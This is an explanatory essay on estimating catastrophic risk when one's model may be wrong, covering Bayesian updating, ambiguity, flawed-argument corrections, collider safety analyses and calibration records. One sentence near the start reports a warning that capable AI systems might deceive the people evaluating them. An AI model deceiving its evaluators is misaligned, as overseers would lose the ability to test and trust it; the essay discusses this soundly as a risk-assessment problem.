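# How to reason about powerful, hard-to-test processes when your model of them may be wrong

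## What is the difference between doubting a number and doubting a model?

Governments, laboratories and companies sometimes have to decide whether to start a process that could do great harm and that nobody can safely test first. The first nuclear device was one example. A new particle collider may be another, and many researchers think a highly capable AI system is too. The decision has to rest on a model of the process, and that model may be wrong. It may be a set of equations, a computer simulation or only a chain of reasoning that ends in a probability of disaster. Epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and decision theory, the study of rational choice, both deal with how an agent should set and revise its beliefs in that position. Statisticians and economists have also worked on the problem, often under other names.

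A process is powerful when errors about it have serious or irreversible consequences. It is hard to test when no safe trial resembles the real run. People can manage a process with only one of these properties. A new airliner can kill hundreds of people, but its builders can put parts in a wind tunnel, fly a prototype without passengers and ground the fleet after a fault. A public ceremony allows no true rehearsal, but a mistake usually causes only embarrassment. When a process has both properties, mistakes are large and people discover them too late. For instance, experiments below critical mass do not reproduce a nuclear explosion. With AI, the test itself may be unreliable. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* warns that sufficiently capable systems might deceive the people who evaluate them. It uses an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which the evaluator is like an eight-year-old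 choosing among adult job candidates, some of them manipulative.

### Some Bayesian vocabulary

Much of the argument uses Bayesian probability, which treats a degree of belief as a number between 0 and 1 and gives a rule for changing it in response to evidence. For example, suppose an engineer must decide whether to pressurise a vessel with a new kind of seal. Before any test, she thinks there is a 10% probability that the seal is defective, which is her prior. She also thinks that a defective seal would leak in a bench test 80% of the time and a sound one 5% of the time. These probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis are called likelihoods.

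The seal leaks. The probability that it would be defective and leak was 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, and the probability that it would be sound and leak was 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. Her posterior, the probability that the seal is defective given that it leaked, is therefore 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. The general rule is P(X | E) = P(X and E) / P(E), where P(X | E) is the probability of X given the evidence E.

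We can use such beliefs to make choices by calculating each option's expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a defective seal would certainly fail in service, at a cost of £1 million, the expected loss is £100,000 before the test and £640,000 after the leak. Paying £200,000 for a perfect replacement is therefore worthwhile only after the leak.

### Parameters, models and ambiguity

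The engineer might doubt the figure of 80%. This is parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers in a model whose form she accepts. She can express it by assigning probabilities to a range of figures, and more bench tests will narrow the range.

She might instead doubt that a defective seal has any fixed rate of leaking. Perhaps the material stiffens in the cold, and all the bench tests took place in a warm workshop. In that case no choice of number would fix the model, because it leaves out temperature, which affects the outcome. This kind of doubt is called model uncertainty. More tests in the warm workshop would make her estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

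If she thinks of the cold, she can add temperature to the model and carry on. Model uncertainty becomes deep when the agent cannot list the alternative models or cannot weight them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) retells an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to list the candidate models of the bag, let alone say how probable it is that the next object will be toothpaste.

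Ambiguity is a different kind of uncertainty, one that an agent declines to express as a single probability. Economists also call it Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction the same year. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) defines it as a situation in which people can imagine the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. He thinks some problems raised by AI may fit this definition.

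The classic illustration is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. The first requires red to be more probable than black, while the second requires black to be more probable than red, since yellow wins either way. People who choose this way seem to be avoiding bets whose odds they do not know. Many experiments have found this pattern, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites work that finds it less common than its reputation suggests.

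The only unknown number in Ellsberg's urn is the count of black balls, so the doubt is entirely about a parameter, yet it produces ambiguity. An engineer who doubts the form of her model may still give each rival form a definite probability and average across them. Whether a doubt is about a parameter or a model therefore doesn't determine whether the agent expresses it as ambiguity.

Economists often divide uncertainty differently. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) follows a scheme by Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci, in which risk is uncertainty about outcomes given one fully specified probability model, ambiguity is uncertainty about which model in a given set is correct, and misspecification is the possibility that the truth lies outside the set. A gambler at Ellsberg's urn faces ambiguity but not misspecification, since she can be sure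 that the true proportion is one of the possible ones. Formenti calls that assurance a luxury that people making decisions about war or disease seldom have.

*Distributionally robust portfolio maximisation and marginal utility pricing* (2021), a paper in mathematical finance, acknowledges that the distinction between ambiguity and misspecification "may appear artificial". It uses the word ambiguity for cases where the models belong to a specific family, often one indexed by a few parameters. The distinction can blur because an agent can usually turn misspecification into ambiguity by enlarging her set of models to include a particular flaw, but only if she has thought of that flaw.

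*Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2023) distinguishes the two doubts by describing two decision makers. One accepts a family of statistical models but doubts any particular prior over them, so she looks for decisions that hold up under other priors. The other accepts her prior but doubts the models themselves (the likelihoods), so she looks for decisions that hold up under models statistically close to her own. Considering only close models is sensible for an econometrician whose equations are roughly right. It may offer less protection when the process is new and powerful and the feared error is a mechanism missing from every equation.

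### Models of one's models

A first-order model predicts what a process will do and with what probability. A second-order model describes how often one's own first-order models fail, how badly, and in which direction. Usage in the literature varies. Formenti, for example, uses "second-order prior" differently, to mean a probability distribution over other probability distributions.

Suppose the engineer's laboratory has modelled forty new components before testing them. In four cases the model left out something important, and in three of those four the component did worse than predicted. This record is relevant to how much she should trust her current calculation, even though it isn't specific to seals.

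A second-order model is different from a "probability of a probability", though the two are easy to confuse. One agent might think the chance of failure is either 10% or 90%, with even odds, while another thinks it is either 40% or 60%, also with even odds. Both should use 50% for a single bet on failure, because only the average matters. The spread becomes useful when they gather evidence, since the first agent has far more to gain from finding out which figure is right. But neither agent's spread accounts for the possibility that both figures come from a defective model. The spread also can't reveal a bias, because a coherent agent's possible figures average out to her present estimate by construction. A record of past models can reveal a bias, and if it shows that models of this sort have mostly been too optimistic, the agent has reason to change her estimate now, before any new evidence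 about the process comes in.

Another related idea is the outside view, which judges a case by the record of similar cases. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman traces the idea to a team he led in the 1970s, which was writing a high-school textbook on judgement and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, he asked the members to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Yet Fox's own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's, because until Kahneman asked, he had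 never connected what he knew about other teams with the forecast for his own. The book took eight more years.

The team forecast from the details of its own plan, a method Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky called the inside view. The outside view starts with the record of a reference class, here other curriculum teams, and adjusts that baseline for whatever is special about the case. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) links over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view and to a habit of treating every problem as unique. Writers have since stretched both terms so far that some people have proposed dropping them, according to the wiki of the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. This section uses the terms only in Kahneman's narrow sense.

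Fox's record was about projects. A second-order model would need a record of forecasts, comparing how long each of those teams expected to take with how long it took. We have one such comparison, from Kahneman's team, which expected to take roughly two years and took eight, and that is very little evidence. The distinction between a record of outcomes and a record of forecasts matters most for a process that is the first of its kind. In early 1945 there had been no nuclear explosions to learn from, but physicists' calculations about other new phenomena did have some track record. It is hard to decide which earlier models are similar enough to count, just as it is hard to choose a reference class for the outside view. Kahneman himself says the outside view's value depends on a well-chosen class, and calls the accuracy of Fox's figures in his own case a fluke.

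### Two coins

Doubt about the model behind a probability can matter a great deal even when it leaves the probability unchanged. An agent has two coins and knows that the first is fair. She knows only that the second lands heads with some fixed long-run frequency r, and she treats every value of r between 0 and 1 as equally probable (a uniform prior). Her probability of heads on the first toss is 1/2 for the fair coin. For the other coin it is the average of the possible values of r, which is also 1/2. If she maximises expected value, she should pay the same for a bet on one toss of either coin.

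Now each coin lands heads once. The fair coin's next toss still has a 1/2 probability of heads. For the unknown coin, the observed head was more probable under high values of r than under low ones, so the high values gain weight and the probability of another head rises to 2/3. This equals the probability of two heads in a row, which is the average of r², or 1/3, divided by the 1/2 probability of the first head. In general, after s heads in n tosses of the unknown coin, the probability of heads on the next toss is (s + 1) / (n + 2), a formula Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century.

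| Tosses so far | Next head, fair coin | Next head, unknown coin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One head | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| One head, one tail | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ten heads | 1/2 | 11/12 |

Philosophers say that the evidence about the two coins has the same balance but a different weight. The belief about the fair coin is also more resilient, meaning that new evidence moves it less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that resilience does not justify preferring the fair coin for a single bet. To defend that preference, an agent has to give up either the single probability or the ordinary rule of expected value, as several decision rules for ambiguity do.

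So doubt need not change a single bet, but it does change how the agent learns. This is also true of second-order doubt, which is more complicated than the case of the unknown coin because the agent doubts the model and not only a number. Suppose she gives a probability of 1 in 100 to the second coin being a machine that shows heads a hundred times and then tails. This suspicion raises the probability of heads on the first toss only from 50% to 50.5%. Then a hundred heads come up in a row. Without the suspicion, she would now give the next head a probability of 101/102. But the machine was certain to produce this run, while a coin of unknown bias had only a 1 in 101 chance of doing so. The two explanations are now about equally probable, so the probability of another head is about 49%.

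The example is contrived because the suspicion specifies the exact toss at which the machine switches. A vaguer suspicion, spread over many possible switching points, would give much less reason to expect tails on the next toss. Still, after a hundred successes, two agents can have very different expectations even if they initially differed only by a 1% doubt about the form of the model.

This arithmetic doesn't favour bad outcomes over good ones. A machine that shows a hundred tails and then heads is just as easy to imagine, and either face could stand for the disaster. Drawing a pessimistic conclusion from model uncertainty therefore requires a further premise about direction. One candidate is asymmetric surprise, the claim that when a model of a process proves wrong, the surprise is more often, or more severely, bad than good. Its defenders compare a new machine to a rocket, which unforeseen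 events seldom improve. If the claim held across a whole class of processes, it might support a standing pessimistic prior, a policy of starting from a high probability of a bad outcome for everything in the class before examining the particular case. The central question about powerful, hard-to-test processes is whether doubt about one's model is enough to justify such a policy.

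## How far should a possible flaw in the argument move a risk estimate?

Suppose experts study a new process and conclude that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008; journal version 2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue that it would be naive to simply adopt this figure, because it is only the probability of a catastrophe if the experts' argument is sound.

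Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The experts' figure is P(X | A), but a decision depends on P(X). Probability theory connects the two:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here P(not A) is the chance that the argument contains a flaw. P(X | not A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, called the fallback probability.

In the paper's main example, the argument looks solid, so its readers give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. They put the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed at 1 in 1,000 too. The flawed case contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The sound case adds slightly less than one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had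 been flawed.

The same reasoning applies when experts call a disaster impossible. They have shown that its probability is zero if their argument is sound, or P(X | A) = 0. Because the argument may be flawed, the overall probability, P(X), can still be above zero.

Correcting for a possible flaw in the argument matters only when the original risk estimate is tiny and the stakes are huge. Raising an estimate from 10% to 10.001% makes no practical difference. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire isn't worth analysing either, but the same chance of a billion deaths amounts to a thousand expected deaths.

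### How often do arguments fail?

The usual division between parameter and model uncertainty leaves out some ways for an argument to fail, such as a slip in the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues therefore split soundness into three conditions. The background theory must be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question at hand. The model that the experts derive from it must also be adequate, and the calculations must be correct. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, astronomers take their theory of gravity from Newton or Einstein. Their model specifies which bodies to include, with what masses and positions, and the calculation then gives the orbits. If calculation errors are independent of the rest, the chance that the whole argument is sound is

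P(A) = P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculation)

With made-up values of 99.9%, 99% and 99.5%, the product is 98.4%. That leaves a 1.6% chance of a flaw, most of which comes from the model.

Each of these failures has happened. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he estimated from heat conduction that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because physicists did not yet know that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the relevant theory but left an important reaction out of their model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

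Actual error rates are harder to find. Ord and colleagues first consider retractions of biomedical papers. The recorded rate was about 6 in 100,000, but one statistical analysis estimated that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. For calculation errors, they use data from hospitals, where staff give the wrong dose in about 1–2% of drug administrations even though lives depend on it. They infer that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation "does not seem unreasonable" for risk analysts. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, which found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly in rounding or transcription.

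None of these figures measures how often a safety argument's conclusion is wrong. Some retractions follow misconduct, many flawed papers are never retracted, and a rounding error rarely overturns a result. The definition of a flaw also affects both the flaw rate and the fallback probability in the formula. If every misprint counts, flaws are common but the fallback probability should be low, because most flawed arguments still have the right conclusion. If only serious errors count, flaws are rarer and the fallback probability should be higher. Combining a flaw rate based on the broad definition with a fallback probability based on the narrow one would exaggerate the risk.

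### Strangelets and black holes

The best-developed applications concern particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that it might make strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the ordinary kinds. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might attract atomic nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth. The physicists who reviewed the danger gave theoretical reasons to doubt that this would happen in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, but they and others also wanted reassurance that relied less on theory.

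The Moon's survival seemed to be evidence that the collider was safe, because cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years, some with energies comparable to the collider's. But Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) noticed a flaw in this argument in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*. A strangelet created on the Moon might move at nearly the speed of light and break up in further collisions, while one created by two opposing beams might be almost at rest and survive.

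They therefore considered collisions between cosmic rays in open space, a few of which are nearly head-on. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars, and the stars would later explode. Since astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, the chance of making a dangerous strangelet must be below about 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. At 20 billion collisions a year, the risk is at most 2 in a billion per year.

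Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument for that conclusion. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The possibility of a flaw would then contribute more to the risk estimate than the calculated bound, unless the fallback probability were below about 1 in 1.5 million.

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent had raised the same worry years earlier in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), writing that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "alarmingly high" when the planet is at stake. He also looked for particular errors, such as the possibility that strangelets decay after anything from a microsecond to a million years. One made in a collider would then last long enough to do its damage, but almost none made in space would survive to reach a star, so counting supernovae would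 give no evidence about the danger. A specific loophole like this is more useful than a general error rate because physicists can investigate how plausible it is. In 2005, after the RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the argument had also overlooked the fact that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, and they corrected for it.

Even a sound bound on a risk may be less reassuring than it seems. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied the strangelet bound for ten years of running, 2 in 100 million, by a world population of 6 billion to get up to 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He stressed that this figure is an upper limit and that the true risk may well be zero, but anyone who relies on the limit alone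 has to ask whether a risk that large would be acceptable.

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN runs near Geneva, might create a microscopic black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, by the legal scholar Eric Johnson (2017), describes how the case for safety changed. In 1999, physicists declared that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might, under certain assumptions. CERN then relied on the theory that small black holes evaporate by emitting Hawking radiation, until a leading expert questioned that theory in 2004.

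The next analysis, *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008), has several layers of argument. The first is that quantum principles require such a black hole to decay almost instantly. If it didn't, it would usually carry an electric charge from the particles that formed it. Cosmic rays would have made similar charged black holes, which would have stopped inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived.

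The longest part of Giddings and Mangano's paper deals with black holes that are both stable and neutral. If extra dimensions alter gravity only at distances below about 20 nanometres, a trapped black hole would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies. If they alter it at greater distances, growth could be fast, but cosmic rays would then have seeded white dwarfs and neutron stars with black holes, and these stars would not have lasted the billion years or more that astronomers observe. The evidence from stars covers distances down to about 1.5 nanometres, so the two arguments overlap. Giddings and Mangano give no probability of disaster, and conclude that there is "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

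Ord and colleagues praise this structure, but ask what an acceptable risk would require. P(X) can't be smaller than the contribution of the flawed case. If society will accept at most L expected deaths, and a disaster would kill the 6.5 billion people then alive, it follows that

P(X | not A) × P(not A) ≤ L / 6.5 billion

To keep expected deaths to 1,000 or fewer, the probability that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the probability of disaster if it is flawed, must be at most about 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. The paper calls it overly bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument, and concludes that the existing safety report should not be the final word.

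This conclusion about the LHC is weaker than it looks, because it depends on which unmeasured numbers one accepts. In their main example, the same authors treated a fallback of 0.1% as reasonable, and that would pass the test. There are also reasons for a low fallback here. Even if the paper is mistaken, a dangerous black hole would require extra dimensions of a suitable form, and it would have to avoid decay, lose its charge and move slowly enough for the Earth to capture it. On the other hand, a limit of 1,000 deaths is generous. Kent suggests that a negligible risk means less than one expected death. With the same flaw rate, that would require a fallback below about 1.5 in a million.

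### Doubt pulls towards the fallback

The examples so far all raise the estimate, so it's tempting to conclude that doubt about an argument always justifies more fear. A rearrangement of the formula shows why that is wrong:

P(X) = P(X | A) + P(not A) × [P(X | not A) − P(X | A)]

A possible flaw should move the estimate from the argument's own figure towards the figure you would use if the argument were flawed, by a fraction of the distance equal to the chance of a flaw. Suppose a forecaster has an argument that makes disaster 99% probable. She thinks the argument is 90% likely to be sound, and would put the probability of disaster at 30% if it were not. The possible flaw should lower her estimate from 99% to about 92% (0.99 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1).

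| Argument's figure | Chance of a flaw | Fallback | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | about 1 in a million |
| 1% | 10% | 30% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| 99% | 10% | 30% | 92.1% |

Ord and colleagues agree that a possible flaw in an argument can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. They say their own examples raise it only because they chose arguments for extremely low probabilities, and almost any estimate used if the argument is flawed will be higher.

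The rearranged formula also shows that the estimate can't move by more than the chance of a flaw, so the forecaster with 90% trust in her argument must stay above 89% whatever her fallback is. To come down from 99% to 50% with a fallback of 30%, she would need to think her argument had a 71% chance of being flawed. Anyone who wants a standing pessimistic prior therefore has to defend a high fallback for the whole class on grounds outside the formula.

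### Does the argument prove too much?

*Probing the Improbable* argues that a small chance of error can condemn an experiment without condemning everything. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, but we know of no plausible way for a falling pencil to cause a catastrophe. Not dropping it therefore seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel.

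Defenders of the LHC made a similar objection. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed told the *New York Times* that there was a minuscule quantum-mechanical chance of the collider producing dragons that might eat us. Johnson calls this a straw man, because the critics had in mind a particular mechanism that established physicists had proposed, and they doubted the arguments that ruled it out. They weren't relying on the fact that quantum mechanics gives almost everything some tiny probability.

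This reply makes the collider case depend on first-order knowledge. Without a mechanism that makes disaster more likely under one choice than the other, the formula gives no reason to prefer acting or not acting. Germany's constitutional court took a comparable view of a woman's attempt to stop the CERN experiments, holding her complaint inadmissible because she had not substantiated it (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010). According to the Australian broadcaster SBS, the court found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about".

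In *Unknown unknowns* (2016), the philosopher Robert Crease rejects the appeal to error more broadly. He distinguishes established probabilities, which rest on sound principles and observed frequencies, from "fictive" ones, which rest on principles that people have merely assumed. He thinks it would be foolish to act on fictive probabilities, and accuses people who invoke unknown dangers of treating a lack of evidence as a reason to act. This complaint is fair when someone can't name a mechanism for the danger. But by Crease's standard, a calculated risk of 2 in a billion is fictive too, since no one has a record of how often similar experiments destroy planets. If we discard such numbers, we lose some of the grounds for reassurance as well as for alarm.

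Many physicists at CERN preferred to avoid numbers. Johnson reports that, according to CERN's chief scientific officer, officials were told to call the probability zero rather than very small. Johnson thinks judges should assess the reliability of safety arguments qualitatively, by looking at the scientists' loyalties and at how long and complicated their reasoning is. His earlier article, *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), has separate headings for defective theory, faulty work, neglect and bias. In effect, he asks judges to form a view of P(not A) without putting a number on it. A court can do this, but doing so leaves the fallback probability unexamined. Johnson also suggests that error rates of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 largely determine the ceiling on the LHC's risk. That ceiling may be far above the actual risk, since the two are equal only if every flaw leads to disaster.

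A more philosophical objection is that the argument applies to itself, because the paper on flawed arguments may contain a flaw. Ord and colleagues agree, and calculate the effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take experts' figures at face value. The overall estimate in the one-in-a-billion example is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million. So even with heavy doubt about their method, the estimate is a tenth of their original answer but still a hundred times the experts' figure.

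I find the objection that the fallback is unknowable harder to answer.

The result depends almost entirely on the fallback estimate, which is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, a fallback of 1 in a million raises the experts' estimate from 1 in a billion to 2 in a billion, while a fallback of 1 in 10 raises it to 1 in 10,000. The formula can show what someone would have to believe to call a risk acceptable, as it did for the LHC, but judging whether that belief is reasonable takes evidence about the process or about how similar arguments have failed.

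### What does a second argument add?

Experts can rely less on the fallback estimate (the risk if the argument is flawed) by finding another argument for the same conclusion. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. With a fallback of 1 in 1,000, the possibility that both are flawed adds 1 in a billion to the risk, compared with 1 in a million for a single argument.

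Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose that each argument's 1 in 1,000 chance of failure includes a 1 in 10,000 chance that an assumption common to both is false. Both arguments then fail in about 1 in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often as if they were independent. Adding a third argument with the same assumption would hardly help. Kent noticed this problem in the case of the RHIC, where people suggested that the theoretical arguments and the astronomical bounds might be convincing together even if neither was convincing alone. The bounds relied on theory, so an error in the theory could undermine both.

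In one respect, the black-hole analysis is unusually well protected against a flaw in one of its arguments. Decay and loss of charge both depend on similar quantum principles. If those principles failed and black holes didn't decay, they would probably keep their charge too, and the Earth's survival would then count as evidence of safety. But Giddings and Mangano use cosmic-ray data in more than one layer of the analysis, and the two of them did all the calculations. They made worst-case assumptions wherever they met an uncertainty, which protects against wrong values for things they considered but not against something they left out.

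Outside checks can catch some of the remaining flaws. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team argue for safety while another tries to demonstrate a danger. Physicists also have a reason to revisit old arguments when new colliders are proposed. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) redid the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's design energy and included ways for black holes to form in space that earlier work had not considered.

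### Which number should people report?

Two people can agree about a model and still state very different probabilities, because one gives P(X | A) and the other gives P(X). The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks this causes many misunderstandings about the risks of AI. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, he contrasts "inside view norms", under which people report what their model implies, with "Knightian norms", under which they first adjust for gaps and flaws in the model. He thinks people can estimate Knightian uncertainty and include it in a probability, so he means something different from the ambiguity in Ellsberg's urn. They can base the estimate on how long they have studied a subject and how many successful predictions they have made, the kind of evidence a second-order model uses.

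Suppose a speaker says there is a 90% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and means that her model implies this. A listener assumes she has already allowed for errors in the model. He replies that nobody can predict the future so confidently, and they argue about epistemology without discussing her reasons. Ngo recommends that she describe her model, for example by saying that she sees very few plausible ways for humanity to survive. If she gives a number, she should say whether it is adjusted for possible errors in the model.

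If the speaker has 60% trust in her model and a fallback estimate of 20%, her adjusted estimate is 62%. Ngo notes that people often add all their unexplained uncertainty to the side without the burden of proof, a shortcut he calls unprincipled. If she counted hers as "no catastrophe", she would report 54%, the same as if her fallback were zero. One commenter on his post points out that doubting a model is reassuring only if the prior one falls back on is reassuring. With a fallback of 80%, her adjusted estimate would be 86%, only slightly below her original 90%.

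## How often do careful models fail, and in which direction?

Estimating how often models fail requires cases in which people said how sure they were before they learned the answer. Such cases could support three different findings, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. Errors may be larger than people's stated confidence implies. They may lean one way, with outcomes worse than predicted more often than better. Or errors may be equally common in both directions, but the bad surprises may do more harm than the good ones make up for.

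### Measurements and their margins of error

The longest record comes from physics. Physicists publish a value with a margin of error, usually one standard deviation, and later measurements show whether the margin was wide enough. If errors followed a normal distribution, about 5% of results would be off by more than two standard deviations and almost none by more than five.

Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared old and new values of quantities such as the speed of light and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. They counted a new result as a surprise if it fell more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations from the old value. Surprises should occur about 2% of the time, but they occurred about 10–40% of the time, according to the summary by Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) in *The Expected Value of Information and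 the Probability of Surprise*. For example, Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was off by three standard deviations because he had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air.

Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, paired the earliest measurement of each of 340 quantities in particle and nuclear physics with the most recent one. He kept only pairs whose new margin of error was at most a quarter of the old one, so that he could treat the new value as the true one. Between 15% and 30% of the old values were off by more than two standard deviations. About 5% were off by more than four, roughly 700 times as many as the bell curve predicts. These figures probably understate the errors, since he also excluded misses of ten standard deviations or more as likely blunders.

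The largest study, Bailey's *Not Normal* (2016), compares measurements with each other, so it doesn't need a true value. Bailey collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, paired measurements of the same quantity, and divided the difference within each pair by the pair's combined uncertainty.

| Type of measurement | Pairs differing by more than 2 uncertainties | By more than 5 |
|---|---|---|
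| Expected under a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

Error margins are less reliable for the fundamental constants than for most other quantities, so a quantity's importance doesn't seem to guarantee realistic margins. Experience helps with some measurements. When six leading national laboratories measured standards such as mass and length, their errors came fairly close to a bell curve, but when they analysed chemicals, their errors had tails almost as heavy as everyone else's. Some causes of error would have been hard to guess. At the LEP, CERN's earlier collider, electric current leaking from a nearby railway affected measurements of a particle's mass for years before anyone suspected the railway.

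Agreement between scientists can also mislead. Isaac's *Escape from Zanzibar* describes how the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed measurements of the speed of light in 1942 and recommended 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. He relied on eight results from six investigators using four methods, and the results agreed with one another twice as well as their margins of error implied. Yet within a decade, better measurements had settled about four standard deviations higher. Birge later suspected that investigators keep looking for mistakes until their result is close to the accepted value, and then stop. The four methods therefore gave less protection against error than four independent arguments would have.

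None of this shows that errors are more often bad news than good. Bailey's measure ignores the sign of a difference, and an overestimate of a particle's mass is neither good nor bad anyway. A miss of many standard deviations can also be tiny in practice. Shlyakhter notes that the 1961 value for the electron's mass was 3.3 standard deviations out, but it was wrong by only about 0.005%. A safety argument with a wide margin would still hold despite an error of that size, but it might fail if the model omitted a whole mechanism. These data provide little evidence of how often that happens.

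### Forecasts

Forecasts of social quantities do worse than measurements. Shlyakhter checked the United Nations' 1973 population projections for 1985 and several sets of projections of American energy use for 1990. The forecasters gave high and low estimates but not the probability that the truth would lie between them, so he assumed 68%. On that assumption, the curve that best fits the errors puts almost half of outcomes more than two standard deviations from the forecast. Energy projections made in 1987 were somewhat more accurate than those made in 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so outcomes fell outside them about as often.

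Some experts do much better. Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite weather forecasters, whose probabilities of rain closely match how often it rains. Forecasters predict many similar events and soon learn whether they were right. Someone assessing the first run of a new process has neither advantage.

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. He found the officials overwhelmingly overconfident, despite their strong incentives to be accurate. They were especially prone to false positives, giving too much credence to claims that turned out to be false. This bias is not necessarily optimistic, because a false claim may exaggerate a threat as easily as an opportunity.

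### Rockets and reactors

Engineered systems are closer to the processes this report covers, because a wrong estimate can kill people. After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reports answers ranging from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. He pointed out that at management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

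NASA eventually flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two vehicles, or about one per 68 flights. If the engineers were right, the chance of two or more losses in that many flights was about 39%, so the record fits their estimate, whereas if the managers were right, the chance was about one in a million. NASA therefore had a reasonable estimate and an absurd one at the same time, and the rule "models are too optimistic" would have described only the second.

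Even the engineers may have been too hopeful about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a NASA analysis, used thirty years of experience to work out how risky the Shuttle had been at each stage. According to the space news site collectSPACE, it concluded that the vehicle was ten times safer by the end than on its first flight in 1981. If the risk at the end was near 1 in 100, the first crew faced a risk of about 1 in 10. The programme's manager said that "there was no way to know at the time".

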